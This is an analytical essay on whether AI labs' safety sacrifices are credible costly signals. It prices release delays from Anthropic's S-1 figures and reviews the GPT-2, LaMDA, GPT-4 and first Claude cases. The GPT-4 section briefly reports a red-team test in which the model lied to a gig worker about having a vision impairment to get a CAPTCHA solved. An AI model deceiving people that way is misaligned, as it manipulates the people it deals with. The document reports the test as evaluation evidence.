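# Costly Signals of Sincerity in AI Labs' Safety Decisions

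## What a costly signal is

A costly signal is an act or pledge that reveals something about the actor because a different kind of actor would lose too much by imitating it. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how employers learn about job applicants, and biologists and international relations scholars have their own versions. It matters for artificial intelligence because several leading AI companies say they put safety ahead of profit, and outsiders cannot check this directly.

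Both sincere and commercial labs would make that claim. Here, a sincere lab is one that would give up some profit for safety even if nobody noticed, and a commercial lab is one that takes a safety measure only when it expects the measure to be profitable. Because a commercial lab gains from looking sincere, it will publish much the same mission statement. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the same whether or not it is true. Cheap talk carries a little information. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It classes private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but allows that consistent statements over a long period might still persuade a sceptic somewhat.

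Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, has written its claim into its legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, describes a public benefit corporation. The company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A body of trustees with no financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. (A duty to balance is weaker than a duty to put safety first.)

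OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit. In its 2018 charter, it declared that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It also promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. Its stated mission, to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, does not rank safety against profit.

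A charter or a legal form is harder to reverse than a blog post. But a commercial lab that wanted goodwill could adopt either, so neither is enough on its own to show whether the lab is sincere.

### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who cannot tell before hiring which of two groups an applicant belongs to. A worker from the less productive group is worth 1 to the firm, and one from the more productive group is worth 2. Applicants can get education, which in this example does not make them more productive. An amount y of education costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money.

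Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some level of education y\* and 1 to everybody else. Nobody then has a reason to buy any amount except zero or exactly y\*. The less productive worker ends up with 1 without the education and 2 − y\* with it, so he doesn't buy it if y\* is above 1. The more productive worker ends up with 2 − y\*/2 if he buys it, so he does if y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly. At y\* = 1.5, buying the education would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25, compared with 1 for either without it.

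If education instead costs everyone y, no threshold separates the two groups. At a threshold of 1.5, both would net 0.5 by studying, so nobody studies. At 0.5, both would net 1.5, so everybody does. A signal distinguishes applicants only if it costs the better ones less, which Spence calls his critical assumption. When costs do differ and a threshold separates the groups, raising it gives the employer no more information. Moving y\* from 1.1 to 1.9 only cuts the productive worker's net gain from 0.45 to 0.05.

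Spence's job market differs from the AI industry in two relevant ways. His applicants look for work so rarely that they have no reputation to protect, whereas a handful of AI labs face the same audiences repeatedly. Reputation gives a lab a reason to keep its word, but it also gives a commercial lab a reason to invest in looking good. Some time after hiring, Spence's employers also learn how productive each worker is, which corrects any mistaken belief about what education indicates. Observers of an AI lab may wait years for a comparable test of its motives, or never get one.

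### Why cost alone is not enough

Biologists reached the same point less directly. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that the peacock's tail is an honest signal of fitness because only a fit male could survive the burden of carrying it. He extended this "handicap principle" to all signals, arguing that they had to be costly, even wasteful, to be reliable. The idea gained wide acceptance after 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm it.

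Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists misread Grafen's result. In the model, signals stay honest because extra display costs a weak male more than a strong one, which is Spence's condition again, and waste plays no part. They conclude that the costs honest signallers actually incur are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derived a general solution for such games, in which an honest signaller's cost can take any value, including a negative one, meaning that sending the signal is itself a benefit. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, write that the potential cost of cheating is what keeps signals honest.

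An AI lab can lose a great deal of money on a safety measure without proving its sincerity, if a commercial lab in its place would have accepted the same loss. A measure that costs a sincere lab very little can still be strong evidence if faking it would have ruined an insincere one.

In Spence's example, the same education costs the two types different amounts, but a week's delay to a product costs a sincere lab and a commercial lab about the same revenue. That loss can be large. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that competition squeezes the margins on a frontier model within a few months of its release, so each week of delay shortens an already brief period of high earnings. The two labs differ in how they benefit from the delay, because a sincere lab values the reduction in risk for its own sake, while a commercial lab counts only the money or advantage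 it gets back. Penn and Számadó's review covers this case too, since differences in benefit can sustain honesty just as differences in cost can. An observer therefore has to estimate what a lab expected to gain from an act as well as what it gave up.

### Four ways to pay

The timing and conditions of the cost also matter. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two methods national leaders can use. They can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through, or sink costs, by incurring them at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that the two methods differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what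 the sender does afterwards. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms.

| | The bill is fixed | The bill depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Sender pays later** | Installment costs | Tying hands |

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, carried all four over to AI in its October 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*.

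Tying hands covers public commitments, such as a promise to test models before release. The clearest example from a lab is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a published policy that matches safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic released a model without the promised safeguards, critics could point to the policy it had broken. The size of any penalty would depend entirely on whether people cared enough to impose one, and a lab can also rewrite its own policy.

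Sunk costs cannot be recovered, whatever happens next. CSET's examples include large investments in facilities for testing and evaluation. According to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic released a 244-page technical report in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic could not recover the staff time and computing that went into the report, whether or not it later sold the model.

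The decision to hold Mythos Preview back fits better under installment costs, which fall due over time, because each month without a general release meant another month of forgone sales. CSET treated Anthropic's delay of its first Claude chatbot the same way. Quek points out that the sender of such a signal can sometimes stop paying. A military base that is too expensive to dismantle commits a government to its upkeep, but a lab can end the cost of withholding a model by releasing it. Until the lab has borne the loss, its announcement is partly a promise, and something else has to make that promise credible.

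Reducible costs are costs that the sender pays up front and can recover by behaving as promised. CSET includes research on more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand. A lab that spends on this research recovers some of the money if it later deploys its systems carefully, because it finds faults earlier. The example is imperfect because a commercial lab also has business reasons to find faults early. A clearer example would be a deposit that the lab forfeits if it breaks a commitment, similar to the escrow schemes that Patell and Guest sketch for governments.

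Quek tested how people respond to the four mechanisms in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read about a country that threatened war over territory and attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. With sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a low-cost threat was no more believable than one with no cost, and credibility rose sharply only at the high cost. Reducible costs made threats more believable even at the low level. The participants judged threats between imaginary countries, so the result applies loosely at best to AI labs. The experiments also measured what audiences believe, not what they ought to believe. Still, the result suggests that small sacrifices by a lab will mostly fail to convince people unless the lab can point to something it would lose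 by going back on them.

### Why reassurance is harder than resolve

Fearon and Quek drew their main examples from threats, where the sender wants to look determined. A lab that talks about safety wants to look trustworthy, which Yoder (2026) argues is systematically harder in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. A leader who publicly vows to fight, and means it, never faces the consequences of backing down. The vow therefore penalises only bluffers, which is about as good as a signal can get. Reassuring acts rarely spare honest senders in this way. A peaceful state that cuts its army, for example, becomes more exposed to its other neighbours.

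A lab that delays a model is in the same position as the peaceful state. It loses sales and ground to competitors even if it is sincere, and if it believes that having a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer, it also expects to lose some of that safety benefit. Sincere labs will therefore avoid the strongest signals and send weaker ones, which commercially motivated labs can copy. So the absence of a dramatic sacrifice is only weak evidence of a commercial motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees this reluctance in the prospectus. Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does, a position that either type of lab could take.

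Costly signals are less informative when the sender expects to grow more powerful. Yoder notes that a rising state with hostile aims has a strong incentive to cooperate while it is weak, since opposition now would keep it from gaining the power it expects later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It undermines sunk costs in particular, because if the eventual prize is big enough, an aggressive state will accept the same sunk costs as a restrained one and wait. A lab that expected enormous future profits could likewise give up some revenue today to avoid interference. Patell and Guest also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge change and so do their aims. Both problems seem to apply to AI companies, though less severely than to the case Patell and Guest have in mind, a state so dominant that nobody could punish it. Courts, regulators and customers can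 still hurt a lab, and they can decide how closely to watch it without being certain of its motives.

Yoder's other obstacle is that it can be unclear which goal an act serves. For example, a lab may support limits on chip exports because it fears what others would do with the chips, or because it wants weaker competitors.

### Who is watching

How much an act reveals depends on what the observer wants to know. Spence made the same point about education, which can be informative for some jobs and useless for others.

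Governments want to know whether a lab will report dangerous capabilities and honour voluntary commitments when doing so hurts it, because that affects how much they need to write into law. Rival labs, much like rival states, want to know whether a competitor would match their restraint or exploit it. A safety researcher weighing a job offer wants to know whether management will back the safety team in the week before a launch. Customers mostly want a reliable product that will still be on sale next year, so for them a lab's readiness to withdraw a model on principle has both benefits and drawbacks. The public, which has the least information, wants to know whether the company would stop if the danger fell mainly on other people.

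Investors are also an audience, and the only one for whom a lab's willingness to forgo profit is plainly bad news. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Leaving a material risk out of a prospectus invites lawsuits, so the warning is not pure candour. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and how much it would really pay for safety in the S-1, to sound like a normal company. A commercial lab would write its prospectus that way, but a sincere lab that needed the money might do the same.

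## How to price a safety sacrifice

Anthropic's prospectus settles little about its motives, but the financial figures in it make it possible to estimate what a safety decision cost the company. The estimate has six steps:

1. Fix the act and its date.
2. Say what a commercial lab would have done in the same position.
3. Estimate the cost that the lab expected at the time.
4. Subtract the benefits that the lab could foresee.
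5. Compare the result with the company's revenue and cash at that date.
6. Judge how much more probable the act was from a sincere lab than from a commercial one.

Steps 2 and 4 are the most open to dispute, because both depend on how a company that cared only about profit would have judged the same act.

### The act and the commercial alternative

An observer can put a price on holding back a particular model between two dates, but not on "taking safety seriously" in general. The dates matter because a lab's finances and its rivals' products change within months.

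The observer also has to check that the lab did what it announced. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers signal good intentions, calls this problem fakeability, meaning how easily a developer can send the signal without taking the action behind it. Delays are fairly easy to fake. A lab whose model isn't ready gives up nothing by announcing that it is waiting for safety tests.

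Even a genuine delay may be only partly a sacrifice, because commercial labs also hold back releases while they test their models, fix faults, wait for computing capacity and worry about lawsuits. If a lab waits four weeks when a commercial lab would have waited three, only one week of the delay is a sacrifice.

A commercial lab's decisions would also depend on its rivals. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), Anthropic was considering in September whether to launch a model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained with GPT-6 Astra. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called for an industry-wide slowdown. A commercial lab in Anthropic's position would have been in a hurry that month, with a rival ahead and a share sale coming. Holding back a finished model then would have sacrificed more than the same delay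 in a quiet period.

### Expected cost and foreseeable benefits

Suppose a lab delays a model expecting to lose $500m, and then loses only $50m because a rival's launch goes badly. It was still willing to give up $500m. The mistake can run the other way too. If a lab takes a position that it expects to be nearly free and a government unexpectedly retaliates, the resulting loss can be enormous without showing that the lab would have accepted it. Where the lab saw a risk, the observer should weight the loss by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing $5bn counts as $500m. (A lab that could not survive losing $5bn would weigh it more heavily than that.)

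The best evidence of what a lab expected a safety decision to cost comes from before the outcome, such as internal forecasts, recent sales or press reports from the time. Later growth is a poor guide because other things affect it too. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors'. Users disliked several of its Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and the data retention terms on another Anthropic model, Fable, caused trouble. Blaming the whole slowdown on a safety decision made that spring would greatly overestimate the decision's cost.

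Likewise, only the benefits a lab could have predicted count against the cost, because an unforeseen windfall cannot have motivated it. Some of these benefits don't depend on anyone believing the lab is sincere. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that it had delayed a frontier model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, by more than a month. It wanted to better protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Weights are among an AI company's most valuable property, so even a lab with purely commercial motives would want to protect them. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), Anthropic did not name the model, date the delay or say whether the launch slipped as a result. The gross cost could therefore be close to zero or very large, while the private benefit is obvious, which makes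 this delay weak evidence of sincerity.

Other benefits depend on what people believe about the lab. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an observer told Fortune (2026) that the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Those officers influence what large companies buy. The comment appeared the same month, so Anthropic could presumably have foreseen the benefit as well. (It also tells investors in the S-1 that safety attracts customers.)

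### The separation condition

Separating these two kinds of benefit lets us state exactly when an act distinguishes the two types of lab. Let C be the cost of the act minus any benefits the lab would get even if no one thought it sincere. Let B be the gain from being thought sincere, and let V be the most money a sincere lab would give up for the safety effect itself.

A commercial lab acts when B is at least C. A sincere lab acts when B + V is at least C. The act is a separating act when

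B < C ≤ B + V.

The net cost, C − B, must therefore be above zero but no greater than V.

In a hypothetical case, acting costs a lab $500m (C) and brings it $200m in commercial benefits (B), and a sincere lab values the safety effect at $400m (V). A commercial lab would lose $300m by acting, so it doesn't act. A sincere lab acts because it counts $600m of benefits against the $500m cost. An observer who sees a lab act, and who has the right figures for C and B, can conclude that the lab is sincere and values the safety effect at $300m or more.

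If B rises to $600m and nothing else changes, the commercial lab makes $100m by acting and the sincere lab comes out $500m ahead by its own reckoning. Both act, so the signal fails, even though C is still $500m. The signal can also fail because the sacrifice is too large. If B and V are each only $200m, a sincere lab would not pay $500m either, and an observer who sees no act cannot tell which type of lab it is.

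The $600m case assumes that audiences take the act at face value, but B depends on how sceptical they are. Suppose instead that audiences start out 50% confident that a lab is sincere, and assume any lab that doesn't act is commercial. B is $600m only if they are certain the lab is sincere, and shrinks in proportion to their doubt. If both types of lab always acted, audiences would stay at 50%, B would be $300m, and the commercial lab would lose $200m by acting. If the commercial lab never acted, audiences would be certain that any lab that did was sincere, and the $600m reward would tempt the commercial lab to act after all. The stable outcome is for the commercial lab to act one time in five. Seeing the act then makes audiences 83% confident, so B is $500m, exactly the cost of acting. The act therefore gives sceptical audiences some information about the lab's sincerity, though it gives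 trusting audiences none. It is unclear how many customers or officials reason this carefully about an AI company.

### Scaling to the company

The separation condition is in dollars, and a rich commercial lab has no more reason to waste $500m than a poor one. But the company's size still matters. A good reputation is worth more to a company with more sales to protect, so B tends to grow with revenue. And a lab that is short of cash may be unable to train its next model after a loss that a richer lab could easily absorb.

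Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that the size of a sacrifice relative to revenue depends heavily on its date. Sacra, a research firm that covers private technology companies, reports revenue of $4.585bn for all of 2025 and $16.956bn for the third quarter of 2026 alone, taking both figures from Anthropic's S-1. A $500m sacrifice would have equalled about 40 days' revenue at the 2025 average, but less than three days' revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

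The $500m sacrifice is also small relative to Anthropic's available funds. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, and $500m is about 0.3% of that. But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4bn, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The sacrifice would have taken a larger share of profit, about a fifth of the quarter's adjusted operating profit of roughly $2.5bn (a 15% margin).

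### From an act to a probability

Outsiders never know C, B and V exactly, and executives inside a lab may disagree about them. A commercial lab will therefore sometimes make a sacrifice that leaves it worse off, and a sincere lab will sometimes refuse one it should have made. It is more realistic to estimate how likely each type of lab would have been to act as this one did. The sincere lab's probability divided by the commercial lab's is the likelihood ratio. The observer then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying their prior odds that the lab is sincere by this ratio.

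Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere lab would take some action with probability 0.6 and a commercial lab with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 2. After seeing a lab take the action, an observer who began at even odds has odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, that the lab is sincere. An observer who began at 20% goes up to 33%.

Suppose the observer then discovers benefits that had been hidden, and decides that a commercial lab would have acted with probability 0.5. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the observer who began at even odds ends at about 55%. Almost all of the evidence has gone, even though the lab gave up just as much revenue. (The benefits would also make a sincere lab somewhat more likely to act, which softens the fall a little.)

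A lab's failure to make the sacrifice is also evidence about its sincerity. With the original probabilities, a sincere lab fails to act 40% of the time and a commercial lab 70% of the time, so an observer who starts out 50% confident that the lab is sincere should drop to 36% after seeing no sacrifice. If the commercial lab acts 50% of the time, the observer should drop only to 44%.

These probabilities are judgements, and careful people can disagree about them. Writing them down at least shows where they disagree. Someone who thinks a delay proves sincerity has to explain why a commercially motivated lab would rarely have delayed, and someone who calls the same delay marketing has to name a benefit large enough to make the delay worthwhile.

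### What the S-1 is good for

Most of the figures for pricing Anthropic's decisions come from its S-1, directly or through the press. The figures are the company's own, and Anthropic states on the cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed" and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, has not judged its accuracy or adequacy. They are still better evidence than a blog post or a leak, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

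In mid-October, before the public filing, Anthropic gave preliminary third-quarter revenue of $16.8bn (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, revised this to $17.0bn. The adjusted operating margin changed more, from a preliminary 11%, according to a press report cited by Mowshowitz, to 15% in the amended filing. The 15% excludes stock-based pay and $2bn of charges for matching employees' donations. With those included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m. Revenue is therefore the safer starting point for a calculation, and any profit figure needs a note of what it excludes.

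The risk section, which takes up 90 pages (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026), needs more care than the accounts. Because companies face legal pressure to list every risk, a warning that something "may" reduce revenue is weak evidence that it has. For example, Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic writes that the regulation it advocates could affect when it releases models and slow its growth. The passage shows that Anthropic had foreseen such a cost by the time it filed, but not how large a cost it expected or how likely it thought the regulation was to pass. The disclosure of the pre-training delay is stronger evidence because it describes something that happened.

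### The price of a one-month delay

A release delay is the simplest sacrifice to price from these figures, though the calculation needs one assumption. If model versions less than six months old earned 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8bn, they earned about $13.4bn, or $4.5bn a month. The amended revenue figure gives almost the same answer. On that assumption, Anthropic could have lost at most roughly $4.5bn in a single month by not having its newest models on sale.

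The true loss from delaying one model would be far smaller than 80%, because that figure covers every version released in the previous six months and a delay holds back only one. Customers waiting for the new model can keep paying for the version they already use, so the lab loses only the revenue the new model would have added.

Computing capacity limits that extra revenue. In *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* (Lauricella), an interview from before the filing, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes points out that Anthropic cannot sell what it has no capacity to run. If its machines are already full, a better model lets it charge more or choose its customers, but not serve many more of them. New models can even bring prices down. Nolan reports that price cuts introduced with new versions, together with contractual discounts, took about $600m off revenue between the second and third quarters.

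Lost revenue also differs from lost profit. Rolfes estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at 44%. He added that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, reports revenue before deducting its cloud partners' share, so the reported figure overstates what it keeps.

The growth rate gives a rough check. Revenue was growing 47% a quarter, or about 14% a month, and averaged about $5.7bn a month in the third quarter. A delay that stopped all growth for a month would have reduced that month's revenue by about $0.8bn, a little over a sixth of the ceiling. One model is unlikely to account for all of the company's growth, so the first month's loss is probably smaller.

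The table shows how the cost changes with the share of the $4.5bn that the lab loses. The shares are assumptions too, and the profit column uses Rolfes's margin.

| Share of the ceiling lost | Revenue lost | Share of third-quarter revenue | Profit lost at a 44% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.23bn | 1.3% | $0.10bn |
| 10% | $0.45bn | 2.7% | $0.20bn |
| 25% | $1.13bn | 6.6% | $0.50bn |
| 50% | $2.25bn | 13% | $0.99bn |
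| 100% | $4.5bn | 27% | $1.98bn |

The figures in the profit column may be too low. If Anthropic has already paid for computing capacity and has no other use for it, losing a sale saves very little, so the loss is closer to the figure in the revenue column. But a lab that is short of capacity can use the freed machines for research or rent less. Nolan reports that Anthropic pays significantly more for capacity on short-term contracts than on long-term ones, so renting less would save it a substantial amount.

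A month's delay can also reduce revenue after the month ends. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, observes that a lab's brand tends to depend on its best model, or on whichever good-enough model is cheapest. If a delay leaves a lab visibly behind a competitor, customers may leave and not return when the new model arrives. If the company lost a month's growth and stayed one month behind for a whole quarter, it would lose about $2.7bn in revenue. The price of a delay therefore depends more on when the rival launches than on any figure in the accounts.

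Losing a quarter of the ceiling means losing about $500m in profit, the same as C in the worked example. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80bn by the end of October 2026. At that rate and a 44% margin, a reputation for care that raised sales by 1.5% for one year would bring in about $530m in profit, enough to cover the loss. A commercial lab could plausibly hope for that much, so a one-month delay by a company of this size does little on its own to show that the company is sincere.

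### Double counting and selection

Observers usually judge a lab on several acts, and combining them can introduce further errors. Two acts with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would move an observer from even odds to 80%, and a third such act would raise that to 89%. Multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if the acts are independent evidence. Restricting a model, publishing a long report on its dangers and setting up a programme for selected partners may all follow from one decision. A commercial lab that had decided to restrict the model would probably publish the report too, since it explains the restriction and impresses customers.

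An observer should judge a later act by how probable it was given the earlier ones. Suppose a lab that has already restricted a model would publish such a report with probability 0.9 if sincere and 0.85 if commercial. The report's likelihood ratio is 1.06, so the observer's probability that the lab is sincere rises from 67% to 68%, not to 80%. Acts taken years apart can also provide overlapping evidence if one commercial motive, such as a wish to sell to cautious banks, explains them all.

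Selection is harder to correct because the observer never sees the missing evidence. Labs publicise their sacrifices and seldom announce when they chose revenue over safety. Suppose a sincere lab and a commercial lab each face ten decisions in which safety and revenue conflict. In line with the earlier probabilities, the sincere lab chooses safety six times and the commercial lab three times. If each publicises its three best examples, their public records look the same. An observer who started at even odds and treated the three examples as independent evidence would become 89% confident that each lab was sincere, although the examples alone give no reason to move from even odds.

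Labs also keep some sacrifices quiet. Anthropic's pre-training delay became public through a legal filing, its prospectus, which makes it less likely that the company staged the delay for publicity. But a prospectus is also selective, because the company and its lawyers decide which past events investors need to know about.

One remedy is to choose the decisions before looking at what the labs did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies against a fixed list of promises, with written criteria for each. For instance, general good practice in cloud security does not count as fulfilling the promise to protect model weights, and a reward scheme for finding vulnerabilities has to cover the company's flagship model. A fixed list shows which promises a company ignored as well as which it kept. But the scores don't measure what each promise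 cost, so a company could score well by keeping the promises that cost it least. An observer can combine the two methods by first listing the kinds of decision in which safety and revenue conflict, such as launches, government contracts and lobbying. The next step is to price what each lab gave up every time such a decision came up, including the times it gave up nothing.

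## Withheld releases from 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each withheld at least one working language model from the public for months, citing safety as a reason. The four best-known cases are GPT-2, LaMDA, GPT-4 and the first Claude. The labs were in very different commercial positions, which helps in judging what a lab seeking only profit would have done.

### GPT-2's staged release

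OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released only a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this staged release and explains that the time between releases allowed OpenAI to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

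OpenAI's release schedule was at least formally open to change. In August, the company wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan to release the full model.

OpenAI published its own and its partners' findings with the final release. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI said it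 had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

By November 2019 other organisations had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 now offered little protection. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of another model, Grover, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

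OpenAI gave up almost no revenue by withholding GPT-2. It was still purely a non-profit in February 2019 and sold no access to its language models until 2020. Labs at the time usually gave such models away and gained prestige, as Google had with BERT in 2018. OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers who expected openness, but got far more press than a free release would have brought. It was also looking for money. That April its researchers showed an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, who had doubts about Microsoft investing, and in July Microsoft invested $1bn. The demonstration didn't depend on withholding anything, but a reputation for having built a dangerously good model is unlikely to have hurt OpenAI's chances of investment.

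The lab may therefore have gained, on balance, from staging the release. If a sincere lab would have staged it with probability 0.6 and a commercial one with probability 0.4, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises an observer's probability that the lab is sincere from 50% to 60%.

It is also unclear whose sincerity the decision to hold back GPT-2 is evidence of. According to Tech Trenches' sceptical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Clark's policy team made the decision, while Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model. Both men then left to co-found Anthropic, so using the decision to judge OpenAI today partly means judging people who now work for its main rival.

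### LaMDA

Google had a capable chatbot nearly three years before ChatGPT. Its researchers described Meena in January 2020, but the company declined to offer even a public demonstration, citing safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and from August 2022 let people try it in a few narrow exercises through a test app. Google did not open a general chatbot to the public until March 2023, when it launched Bard, which was built on LaMDA.

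Google had published principles for AI, but it did not present itself as the cautious lab, and it had strong commercial reasons to delay releasing a chatbot. Most of its revenue came from advertising, mainly beside search results. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on an advertisement, and each answer costs more to produce than a page of links. In December 2022, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. A few weeks earlier, Meta had taken down a science-writing model called Galactica after three days of public ridicule over its false answers.

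Waiting hurt Google even before ChatGPT, as two of LaMDA's main creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company. Still, a lab with commercial motives would probably have waited in Google's place, with a probability of perhaps 0.7, compared with 0.8 for a lab sincerely concerned about safety. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so Google's decision to wait is almost no evidence of sincerity.

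Google's later conduct also points to a commercial calculation. After ChatGPT appeared, its leaders declared a "code red", and Bard was open to the public within four months. LaMDA's tendency to make things up had not gone away in that time. (Google had, however, been able to watch millions of people use a rival's chatbot without a disaster, and a sincere lab might have updated on that too.)

Google's LaMDA shows that a lab can hold back a chatbot for years without any unusual concern for safety. It is unclear how far this applies to Anthropic, because a start-up has no search business to undermine and much less reputation to lose.

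### GPT-4 and its system card

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on March 14, 2023. It said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, and that more than 50 outside experts had probed the model for dangerous behaviour. It published the results in a system card, a document describing a model's risks and the measures taken against them. In one test by an outside group, GPT-4 told a gig worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

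A purely commercial lab would not have released GPT-4 in August 2022 either, because the model still needed further training to follow instructions. Much of the work that made it safer also made it easier to sell. If a commercial lab would have spent four months on this work, three months of the seven-month delay were a sacrifice.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in early February rather than waiting until March. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz discusses confirmation that someone at Microsoft had already tested an early version in India without the safety board's approval.

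In December 2022 OpenAI was reportedly telling investors to expect $200m of revenue in 2023. Three months of that revenue is $50m, and GPT-4 would have earned only part of it, since ChatGPT was already running on an older model. The expected net cost of the delay was therefore probably some tens of millions of dollars at most, and OpenAI was then negotiating an investment from Microsoft worth billions. If the probability of withholding the model was 0.8 for a sincere lab and 0.65 for a commercial one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2.

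According to the system card, OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect the race between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would reduce the pressure on others to speed up. OpenAI launched without the extra delay and published the prediction. Few decisions in the public record show so clearly a lab passing up a predicted safety benefit. But a sincere lab could also have decided that the effect was too small to justify a six-month delay, and a purely commercial lab would have had little reason to publish the forecast.

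### The first Claude

Anthropic launched Claude on the same day as GPT-4, but it had already had a chatbot for some time, though accounts differ on how long. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the training of the first version to spring 2022, while Thompson (2023) says the training finished in August. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, places the decision not to release it in summer 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees. In April 2022, the company's researchers published a paper on training an assistant to be helpful and harmless, using models of up to 52 billion parameters, which is some evidence from the time that the company had a working assistant.

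Anthropic said in March 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating them. It had therefore used Claude for safety research, and began to deploy it once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. According to NDTV, Amodei gave a similar reason on a podcast in February 2026, saying he had worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build the systems safely.

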